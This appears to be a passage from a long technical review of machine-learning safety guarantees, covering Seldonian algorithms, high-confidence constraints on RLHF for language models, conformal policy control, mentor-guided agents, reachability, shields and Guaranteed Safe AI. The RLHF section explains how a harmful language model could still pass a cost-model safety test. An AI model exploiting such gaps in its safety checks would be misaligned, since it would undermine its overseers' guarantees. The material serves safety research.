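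Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap was 0.28 grade points for linear regression and 0.27 for both a neural network and a random forest. The basic quasi-Seldonian algorithm reduced the gap to 0.03, and a variant that added a penalty for discrimination reduced it to 0.01. The fairer predictions had a slightly larger squared error overall.

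An ordinary penalty without a safety test could also work here, but only with the right weight. A weight of 1 reduced the gap to 0.04, while a weight of 0.1 left it at 0.26. The quasi-Seldonian variant kept the gap within the tolerance with either weight, so it would still have protected a user who chose the wrong one.

The experiment shows that the method can produce useful predictions from real data, but it is weak evidence that the failure rate stays below 5%. The researchers trained each algorithm on all students but one, predicted that student's grade, and repeated this for every student. Any two of these training sets are almost identical, so the 43,303 runs give little more evidence about the failure rate than a single run would.

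A second experiment on the same students tested the failure rate more directly. The algorithms now had to predict whether a student's average grade would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness from earlier research:

| Definition | What must be similar for women and men | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share of students predicted to get high grades | The lower share is at least 80% of the higher |
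| Demographic parity | Share of students predicted to get high grades | Difference of 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rate | Difference of 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | Difference of 0.2 |
| Equalised odds | Both error rates | 0.35 |

For each definition and each amount of training data, the researchers ran 250 trials with different samples of students. They checked every classifier on a larger set of students outside its training sample. Both the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian versions violated the fairness limit in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. Standard classifiers typically violated it regardless of the amount of data. Two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition.

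Failure rates alone overstate the advantage of the Seldonian algorithms, which can avoid failure by returning NSF, while the other methods always returned a classifier. Thomas and colleagues also reported how often each algorithm found a solution, and they acknowledge that their algorithms sometimes had low accuracy and often returned NSF when data were scarce. With enough data, the Seldonian algorithms consistently returned fair classifiers that were about as accurate as the best alternatives.

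The two rival methods were not designed for all five definitions either. But they often returned unfair classifiers when the training sets were small, even under the definitions they were designed for. This result matters more because it shows what can go wrong when an algorithm aims for fairness without checking whether it has enough data.

### Adjusting insulin doses

A policy is harder to test than a classifier. The hospital can run a new classifier on old records to see what it would have predicted, but records of a patient's blood sugar only show what happened under the doses the patient took. Trying out a new dosing policy on patients to see whether it is safe could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

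Thomas and colleagues dealt with this through importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would do. Their diabetes simulation started with a probability distribution over policies for calculating the insulin dose before a meal. Each candidate was a different distribution over the same policies. If the original distribution selects a policy on 10% of days and the candidate would select it on 30%, each recorded day with that policy counts three times. The weighted average then estimates how the patient would do under the candidate. This works only for policies that the original distribution could have selected, because otherwise there are no records to weight.

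The diabetes algorithm doesn't split its data. It assumes the user supplies a small number of candidates, and it divides δ among the tests. With four candidates and δ at 0.05, it calculates five bounds, one for each candidate and one for the current policy. Each bound may have a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. These probabilities are approximate because the algorithm uses t-tests, which makes it quasi-Seldonian. It returns the candidate with the best predicted performance among those that pass.

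The approach suits a user who has a few ideas for improving a treatment. The user doesn't need to know which ideas are safe, but still has to know enough to propose them, which takes more than recognising harm.

The simulated user measured harm by the prevalence of low blood sugar, with especially large penalties for dangerously low levels. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm would also accept simple labels for good and bad days, but Thomas and colleagues used this graded measure. Over 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more prevalent, whereas the algorithm that relied on a penalty alone often did. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm could also improve on the starting policy with one to five months of data.

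If the true failure rate for a given amount of data were 1.5%, all 200 trials would succeed only about 5% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that failures were rare in this simulator, but it is not evidence about patients. Thomas and colleagues state that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

### Language models

Members of the same research group have since applied this structure to more tasks. UMass Amherst describes work from December 2019 on contextual bandits, algorithms that choose one action for each new case and learn from the outcome. The researchers used real data to limit unfairness when predicting loan repayment and future crime, and when improving an online tutorial.

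Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In an existing method called Safe RLHF, people judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. The method trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements, then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. But it does not guarantee that the finished model stays below that limit.

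Chittepu and colleagues add a safety test. Their harm measure is

g(θ) = (average cost of the responses of model θ) − τ

where the cost model C assigns the costs and τ is the limit the user chooses. Some of the prompts, the questions or instructions that people give the model, are set aside for the test. During training, the algorithm enforces a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit by adding a margin to the average cost, so that the candidate is more likely to pass. It then runs a t-test on the candidate's responses to the unused prompts and returns either the candidate or NSF. After NSF, the user may go back to the original language model.

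The researchers tested the method on three small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. With the smallest model, δ at 0.1 and training sets of 1,000 prompts, none of 30 trials produced an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would have only about a 4% chance of producing no unsafe models. However, the trials were not fully independent, because the researchers created the training sets by repeatedly sampling from the same data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the researchers never saw the test stop an unsafe model.

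Chittepu and colleagues also trained one model with each method at each of five cost limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF met the first three limits but exceeded the last two, while the new method met all five. The researchers acknowledge that one run per limit is not enough to establish a failure rate. They also had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, compare the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged the new method's responses more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29.

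However, the guarantee applies to the learned cost model's scores, not to harm as people would judge it. If the cost model gives a low score to dangerous medical advice, a language model that often gives such advice can pass the safety test. The test also limits only the average cost, so a language model can pass despite a few very harmful responses if enough of its other responses are harmless.

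The way the cost model learns creates a further difficulty. It is trained to predict which of two responses people consider more harmful, using the formula

Pr(response 1 is more harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C₁ − C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are the two costs. Only the difference between them matters. Costs of 2 and 0 give a probability of about 88%, and so do costs of 102 and 100. The comparisons therefore cannot determine which cost separates acceptable responses from harmful ones, and a limit of zero has no fixed meaning. Safe RLHF includes extra terms in training that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these out. Their test can show that a model's average cost is below τ, but somebody still has to work out what that cost means in practice.

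The proof also assumes that people will send the same kinds of prompts after training as before, and that the average cost in the test follows a normal distribution. By Thomas and colleagues' 2019 standard, an algorithm that relies on a t-test in this way is quasi-Seldonian. Chittepu and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if the costs have known limits.

### What moves from the user to the designer

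Thomas and colleagues say their framework shifts a burden from the user to the designer. To set a hard constraint, the user has to know which solutions belong to S before the algorithm starts. The designer of a Seldonian algorithm instead has to build a test that works for any harm measure a user later chooses from a broad class, and prove that it fails with probability at most δ. This is harder than designing an ordinary algorithm, and searching for a candidate takes more computation. But the designer does the work once, and a geologist or employer can then use the algorithm without expertise in statistics.

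UMass Amherst concludes from this division of labour that when a machine learning system misbehaves, researchers should ask how they could have designed the algorithm to let its user avoid the outcome, instead of what the user did wrong.

Users still have to choose g, the tolerance and δ, provide data that represent the conditions in which they will use the solution, and decide what to do when the algorithm returns NSF. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't give machines a sense of morality or human-like values, and that it doesn't address undesirable behaviour the user never considered. They present their algorithms as proofs of principle that other researchers should improve on, especially by making the algorithms need less data and making it easier for users to define harm.

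## The view that known-safe behaviour can stand in for a safe set

A Seldonian algorithm doesn't need its user to name a safe solution in advance, but many users could. A hospital that wants better insulin doses already has a dosing policy its doctors trust, and a company that wants a more helpful chatbot usually has an older model with an acceptable record. Such a baseline is one known member of the safe set S. Some researchers argue that nobody has to work out what else S contains, because an algorithm can start from the baseline and depart from it only as far as the evidence supports.

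Suppose, in the simplest version, that the baseline breaks a rule in 2% of cases and the new policy makes no action more than 1.5 times as likely as the baseline does. The new policy then breaks the rule in at most 1.5 × 2% = 3% of cases. The user doesn't need to know which actions break the rule, but the 2% figure has to be accurate, and the new cases have to resemble the old ones.

The likelihood ratio is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the baseline. Over a task with many steps, these ratios multiply, so small changes at each step can produce a large change overall.

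### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Reinforcement learning researchers have a related goal called safe policy improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) defines it as training a policy that performs better than the baseline with high probability. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche and colleagues, 2017) had earlier proposed a simple algorithm for this, which copies the baseline wherever the data are too scarce to judge an action and looks for improvements everywhere else.

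Suppose doctors gave patients in a certain condition treatment A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and there are too few records of C to judge it. The new policy keeps C at 20%, however good or bad those few results look. It gives the other 80% to whichever of A and B has better estimated results.

Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the sharp division between certain and uncertain actions with a gradual one, so the policy can change more where the estimates are more reliable. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes dealt with cases such as crop management, where people made the decisions and nobody wrote down their policy. They estimated the baseline policy from the records and still proved a guarantee relative to the true baseline.

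"Safe" in this work means that performance is unlikely to get worse. If the performance measure leaves out a side effect, the new policy can cause more of it.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, limits harm directly. It needs a baseline π₀ and an optimised policy πₜ, which someone has trained to perform well and which may be unsafe. It combines them into a capped policy:

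π(a) = min( πₜ(a), β π₀(a) ) / ψ

Here β is the cap. ψ is the sum of the numerators over all actions, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very large β gives the optimised policy, and a small enough β gives the baseline.

Suppose a company's chatbot can answer a health question in three ways, and recommending a medicine breaks the company's rules. The table shows how often each policy gives each answer.

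| Answer | Baseline | Optimised policy | Capped, β = 1.5 | Capped, β = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a nurse | 90% | 40% | 72.7% | 85.8% |
| Give general advice | 8% | 50% | 21.8% | 11.3% |
| Recommend a medicine | 2% | 10% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

A β of 1.5 lets violations exceed 3%. The numerators add up to only 0.55, so dividing by their sum raises the share of medicine recommendations from 3% to 5.5%. The 1.5-times argument applies to the final probabilities, and their ratio here is about 2.7. Setting β to 0.66 lowers that ratio to about 1.4.

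### Choosing the cap from the baseline's records

The company could choose β so that the final ratio never exceeds 1.5, but this ignores what its records show about which answers break the rules. Prinster and colleagues use the records to choose β, given α, the average harm the user will tolerate:

1. Start with the smallest cap, which reproduces the baseline.
2. Weight each of the baseline's records by how much more or less often the capped policy would take the recorded action.
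3. Add an imaginary record with the worst possible harm and the largest weight any action could receive.
4. If the weighted average harm is at most α, raise the cap and repeat. Stop at the first cap that fails, and use the last one that passed.

The weights in step 2 come from the diabetes experiment of Thomas and colleagues. The imaginary record comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that treats the next case as one more draw alongside the recorded ones. The outcome of the next case is unknown, so the method assumes the worst possible outcome.

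Suppose the chatbot company tolerates a 3% violation rate and has 1,000 records that match the baseline's percentages exactly, so 20 contain violations. If it raises β in steps of 0.01, the estimate is 2.97% at 0.66 and 3.01% at 0.67, so the company uses 0.66. With only 100 records, the imaginary record matters much more, and the final ratio cannot go above about 1.01. With 50 records, the estimate is 3.9% even for the baseline, so the company has to keep using the baseline until it has more data.

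The records can also justify a much larger departure from the baseline. Suppose instead that the 20 violations were referrals to a clinic that had closed, and that the other two kinds of answer were harmless. The optimised policy makes fewer referrals, so the weighted records show less harm. The company could then use the optimised policy without any cap, at an estimated risk of about 1.5%, even though it is more than six times as likely as the baseline to give general advice.

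The company has to stop at the first failure because the estimated risk may rise and fall as β grows. A later cap could pass by luck, and using it would bring back the bias of choosing whichever candidate looks safe.

### Answering with the capped policy

The company can calculate three probabilities by hand, but a language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate ψ exactly. Rejection sampling avoids the calculation. The optimised model drafts an answer, and a small program keeps the draft with probability

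min( 1, β π₀(a) / πₜ(a) )

or discards it and asks for another. With β at 0.66, the program keeps every referral, about 11% of the general advice and about 13% of the medicine recommendations. It keeps about 47% of all drafts, so an answer takes a little over two drafts on average. The program can also take its drafts from the baseline, using a different formula, which works better when β is small.

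This lets a company use a model that someone else trained, without retraining it, if the company can calculate how likely each draft is under both models. Prinster and colleagues consider this the greatest difference from Seldonian algorithms. A Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns, but it cannot make an unsafe policy from another source safe enough to use.

### The theorem and its conditions

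Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm L of the next action satisfies

E[L] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) ε

where B is the worst possible harm and ε measures how much the choice of cap depends on single records. More precisely, ε is a limit on the average relative change in β when one record takes the place of another. For the chatbot, B is 1 and α is 0.03. If ε were 0.01, the theorem would limit the average rate of violations to about 4%, a third more than the company wanted. A strict tolerance therefore needs a very stable choice of cap.

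The theorem has several other conditions:

- The baseline's true average harm is at most α.
- The questions people ask come from the same distribution as before.
- The optimised and capped policies can take exactly the same actions as the baseline.
- At least the smallest cap passes the check, which the user can verify.

The third condition limits what the method can discover. An action the baseline never takes has a cap of zero, so the new policy can't take it either.

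The theorem also assumes exact weights. With several rounds of data collection, calculating the weights would mean considering every order in which the records could have occurred. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample, so their experiments test an approximation of the method they proved correct.

### Three experiments

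The first experiment tested a related method that adjusts a filter instead of a policy. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered medical questions, and other software had split the answers into separate claims. The filter removed claims with low confidence scores to keep the average share of false claims among the rest below a limit. Removing a true claim can raise that share, for example from 20% to 25% if one of five claims is false. Prinster and colleagues tried 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, each on 25 random splits of the data. The false share stayed at or below the limit throughout, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also judged which of its own claims the reference answers supported, so "false" here means judged unsupported by that model.

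The other two experiments tested policy control itself. In one, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three data sets, with between 1,503 and 33,005 records. It tended to choose records whose outcomes were hard for it to predict, and the researchers had used an artificial rule to mark many of these as off limits. With the limit α set at 20%, Conformal Policy Control kept violations at that level while the predictions improved. In some cases they became more accurate than without a limit.

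The last experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and the researchers retrained it after each round. Some sequences were infeasible, meaning that they broke the rules of the task. With no limit on the share of infeasible sequences, that share rose above 80%. Conformal Policy Control kept it close to the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, the search found slightly better sequences than it did with no limit, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on infeasible ones.

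These results show that the cap works and can make a search more efficient. They are weaker evidence that it would prevent serious harm, because the violations in both experiments were artificial and the limits were far looser than a hospital would accept.

### Average harm compared with confidence

A Seldonian algorithm limits the chance of returning an unsafe solution, while Conformal Policy Control limits the average harm over the data sets a user might have collected, and neither guarantee implies the other.

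Suppose 100 companies each use their own data to choose a policy, and each tolerates violations of a rule in 3% of cases. If 90 end up with policies that violate the rule 1% of the time and ten with policies that violate it 21% of the time, the average is 3%. This satisfies a guarantee about average harm, but a tenth of the companies have a policy that violates the rule seven times as often as they accepted. A behavioural constraint with δ at 5% would not allow this.

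Suppose 95 companies have policies that break the rule exactly 3% of the time, and the other five have policies that always break it. This satisfies the behavioural constraint, but the average rate of rule-breaking is 7.85%. Prinster and colleagues say that high-probability guarantees give more protection against the worst outcomes, while guarantees about averages are less cautious and so allow more improvement from the same data.

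Their guarantee also averages over questions, so a chatbot could break the rule in 30% of its answers to a tenth of its users, never break it for anyone else, and still meet the 3% limit. A Seldonian algorithm has the same problem if its user measures harm as an overall average, but the user can add a separate constraint for each group.

The two approaches can also be combined, because the Seldonian safety test works no matter how the algorithm chose its candidate. A company could use some of its records to choose a capped policy and the rest to test it. The company would need more data, but it would have a high-probability guarantee for a policy that is likely to pass.

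### Exploring without a safe starting point

An agent with no baseline has to learn what its actions do by trying them. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied what happens without this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

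They studied agents that are asymptotically optimal, which means that their choices eventually become as good as possible from wherever they are, in every environment a computer could simulate. This standard is modest in one respect, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still meets it if it does as well as possible inside the trap. Researchers have built agents that meet it, including one in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that explores more when it expects to learn more.

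Cohen and colleagues proved that for any event, such an agent will eventually either cause it or lose every real opportunity to cause it. One such event is the agent's own destruction. The proof has two steps:

1. The agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has tried some behaviour ten times with bad results and then stops for good. Its experience fits a second environment, identical so far, in which an eleventh attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. An agent that never makes that attempt is not optimal in the second environment, so it breaks its guarantee.
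2. Repeated risks become near certainties. If a behaviour has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. With unlimited attempts, it falls to zero.

The theorem assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues note that the same result holds for the existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

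The result applies to agents that aim to be optimal in every computable environment. An agent can avoid it by giving up that aim, and Cohen and colleagues think an agent can reasonably stop exploring when the likely gain no longer justifies the risk. But such an agent needs some reason to believe that an untried action is dangerous, and it can't learn this from its own experience without taking the risk.

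### Asking a mentor

A mentor can supply this missing knowledge. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its next actions, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. The design is idealised because Mentee starts with a probability for every computable environment and for many possible mentor policies, including the mentor's actual policy.

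The mentor doesn't have to be an expert at the task, but must be trusted not to cause the disaster in question. Cohen and colleagues also point out that mentors may avoid dangerous actions they couldn't recognise as dangerous, because the actions are too complicated or unfamiliar to occur to them. For example, a pilot may never try a fatal combination of controls, even if they couldn't pick it out from a list. Relying on a mentor's behaviour therefore requires less of people than the Seldonian approach does.

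*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent can learn from a mentor and gradually stop asking for help. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent succeeds if, as T grows, its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

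To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the agent must be able to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe, and L limits how fast that probability can fall as situations become less alike.

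Their first theorem is that this assumption isn't enough. In the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that the agent can't learn anything about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, and the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

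Their second theorem shows that an agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that isn't too complex. The algorithm keeps a weighted list of policies the mentor might be following and updates it by asking the mentor at random moments, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take, which limits how bad each mistake can be.

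The agent may need to ask questions for a very long time. The theorem limits the share of steps on which it asks, and this limit shrinks roughly in proportion to T to the power of −1/(4n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Halving the limit takes about 64 times as many steps with one feature, and about four trillion times as many with ten. An actual agent may ask less often than the limit allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a person could soon stop supervising it.

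The agent's safety also depends on the mentor's. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe at each step, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps is about 37%, and an agent that matches the mentor does no better. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. They leave open whether similar guarantees are possible when the agent must also earn high rewards in a world where some actions can't be undone.

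### How anyone knows that the baseline is safe

The obvious objection is that these methods still assume part of the answer. Anyone who accepts the baseline policy or trusts a mentor's behaviour has already decided that at least one policy belongs to the safe set S.

Defenders can reply that judging one policy is much easier than judging all of them. People chose the baseline before anyone examined its record, so there is no bias from picking the best-looking of many candidates. The baseline has also been in use, so its record already exists. Prinster and colleagues add that any existing policy will do if the user accepts its level of risk, and that users who know little can choose a loose α. But a loose α makes the condition easier to meet only by weakening the guarantee.

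The reply is convincing for policies with long records of harms that people notice and write down. Even then, the record leaves some doubt about the true violation rate. As in the hospital's test, 20 violations in 1,000 cases is a rate of 2%, but the upper bound is about 2.9%. If the company then makes actions up to 1.5 times as likely, the limit is about 4.4%, not the 3% calculated from the observed rate.

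A useful baseline must also be varied enough to include the better behaviour the user hopes to find, while still being safe enough to accept. A robot that stays switched off is known to be safe, but its record contains only one action. Every other action has a cap of zero, so no amount of data from this baseline would allow the robot to move. A robot that moves at random tries everything, but few people would accept the risk. Doctors who adjust doses from patient to patient may provide a suitable baseline, but the first robot of a new kind has no such record.

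## The view that a world model can yield the safe set

The builders of a new robot have no record of its behaviour, but they know its weight, the strength of its motors and the laws of mechanics. Before switching it on, they can use this knowledge to write a world model and calculate what the robot could do. Researchers who favour this approach agree with Thomas and colleagues that finding the safe solutions takes detailed knowledge of the problem. They propose to write that knowledge down in a form that lets a computer work out what is safe.

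### Working backwards from the accident

Control engineers do this with a method called backward reachability. They describe each situation by its state, which for a car might be its speed and its distance from an obstacle, and then sort the states:

1. Mark the forbidden states, such as every state in which the car has hit the obstacle.
2. Mark every state in which all available actions lead to a state that already has a mark.
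3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new. The states without a mark are safe.

Suppose a toy car moves along a row of squares towards a wall. Its speed is the number of squares it moves each turn, up to 3, and the driver can change it by one before each move. The first round of step 2 marks speed 2 with no free squares ahead, because the car still moves one square after braking, and speed 3 with no free squares or one. The second round marks speed 3 with two free squares, because braking there uses both squares and leaves the car at speed 2 with none, which is already marked. The third round adds nothing, because a car at speed 3 with three free squares can move two squares, then one, and then stop.

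In the state that the second round adds, a driver who brakes won't hit the wall this turn but will hit it on the next, whatever they do. A rule against actions that cause an immediate crash would miss this.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the version for speeds and distances that vary continuously, replaces the marks with numbers. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the formula as

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

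The world model is f, which gives the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The function h is negative exactly in the forbidden states, so its sign is the opposite of the harm measure's. V(s) is the lowest value h will reach if the agent acts as well as possible from s onwards, and a state is safe if V(s) is zero or above. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer has to recalculate it until the values stop changing.

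This sorts states, whereas the safe set S contains policies. But a policy that starts in a safe state and always chooses an action leading to another safe state can never cause the accident, so it belongs to S. A small program can enforce this by checking each action a neural network proposes and replacing any that would lead to an unsafe state, so nobody has to judge the network from its weights.

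### Thirty metres from an obstacle

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. At 20 m/s, it needs 25 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s² and 50 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². A car travelling at that speed 30 metres from an obstacle is therefore safe under the first model and unsafe under the second. If h is the distance to the obstacle, V is 5 metres under the first model and −20 metres under the second.

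The calculation is correct both times, but an engineer who uses the first model for a car with worn brakes gets a proof that doesn't apply to that car.

Engineers can guard against this by putting their uncertainty into the model. They can assume the braking rate could be anywhere between 4 and 8 m/s² and accept only states that are safe throughout that range, which requires a stopping distance of 50 metres. If the range has to include ice, with a braking rate of 1 m/s², the distance rises to 200 metres. A car 30 metres from the obstacle could then travel at no more than about 7.7 m/s, even on a dry road. The grid operator who didn't know how much shortfalls varied faced a similar trade-off, between caution and cost.

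### The cost of the calculation

The simplest way to compute V is to divide each quantity in the state into steps and store a value for every combination. With 100 steps each, speed and distance give 10,000 states. Six quantities give 100⁶, or 10¹², states, and storing a four-byte number for each takes four terabytes. A robot arm with six joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, which makes twelve quantities and 10²⁴ states. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit for accurate grid methods at fewer than six quantities in most cases.

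Researchers use neural networks to handle systems too large for a grid. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes one such method, DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the continuous-time equation for V at randomly chosen states. DeepReach has difficulty locating the boundary between safe and unsafe states when a system has many dimensions and complicated dynamics. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports a filter for small racing cars that takes more than 16,000 numbers as input. The filter worked on tracks not used in training and on a physical remote-controlled car.

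However, a network that approximately satisfies the equation doesn't prove anything by itself. If the true V is −3 metres and the network's estimate is 5 metres too high, the filter treats a doomed state as safe. The racing result is good evidence that learned filters can be useful, but the strict guarantee holds only if someone checks the network's answer separately.

### Shielding

The model can also be much simpler than the world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the backward calculation to build a filter, called a shield, for agents that are still learning. The user supplies an abstraction, which is a coarse world model that has to allow everything the real environment can do. The user also supplies a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. For example, the formula G(level < 100), where G means "always",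 requires a water level to stay below 100 at all times.

One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear. The agent should learn to save energy, but nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level.

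A computer combines the rule and the abstraction into a game with 602 states. One player, the environment, chooses how the water level changes within the limits of the abstraction, and the other player controls the valve. Working backwards, the computer finds every state from which the second player can always obey the rule. The shield then blocks any action that might take the system out of those states.

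In the tank, the shield stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow would add 6 litres. When the water runs low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. If the valve closed at 3 litres, it would have to stay closed for three seconds, and the tank could empty in that time.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement works even with a finished policy that nobody understands, but the shield then has to stay in place permanently because the policy may still choose unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment the abstraction allows, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

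The user of a shield needs less knowledge than the original objection suggests. In the water tank example, someone has to know the limits on the flow of water, but the agent can learn about the heater from experience. Alshiekh and colleagues criticise earlier methods for requiring a precise model that is difficult to obtain, whereas the shield for the tank needs only a few limits. They still accept that an agent can avoid all undesirable states during exploration only if someone supplies outside knowledge.

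The proof guarantees safety only if those limits are right. If the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, the valve player wins under the rules of the game, so the proof no longer guarantees that the shield will prevent an overflow. For example, if a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102, and the tank would overflow even though the shield had worked as designed.

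### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this way of working from tanks and vehicles to AI systems in general, including very capable ones. The approach combines a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable, so it serves as the harm measure g. The verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least gives a numerical bound on the risk that it doesn't.

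Proponents of this view argue that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence that a system is safe. If a self-driving car completes a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. But people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and the estimate may then no longer hold. An engineer with a model of other drivers could examine that possibility in advance.

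Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models that people can test against human-made ones | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
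| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Test templates with random contents |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Logical rules with learned definitions of some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Rules that AI systems write and people audit in full | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
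| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in every context | The level 6 search, guided by internal states |
| 8 | | | A search with known coverage after a limited time |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A level 9 proof that people can read and check |

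They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. A single system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. A Seldonian algorithm would be at level 0 for its world model, since it relies on a sample of data and includes no description of what causes the harm.

#### Where the world model comes from

Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt this is possible for systems that deal directly with the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They suggest AI systems could write those models, ideally as programs that experts can read. They also consider methods that learn a probability distribution over many theories, so a system is less likely to be confident and wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

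*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of this idea called Scientist AI. Scientist AI would generate theories that explain the available data and estimate how likely each answer is to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. A company could use it as a guardrail that calculates the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a chosen limit.

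People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues think it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both highly accurate and understandable. They propose listing the things a person might do, without estimating how likely each is, and requiring the AI system to be safe in every case. A self-driving car would then have to be ready for a pedestrian to step into the road at any moment. This avoids the need to predict what the pedestrian will do, but the car may have to drive very slowly through a town.

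#### Finding proofs and checking them

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so users don't have to trust or understand whatever found it. An AI system could search for the proof, and this well-understood program could reject any mistakes. No method can settle every case, because the general problem is undecidable, but a user needs a proof only for the system they want to use.

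The braking car shows how a good proof can also avoid the cost of a grid. Let

B = d − v²/(2b)

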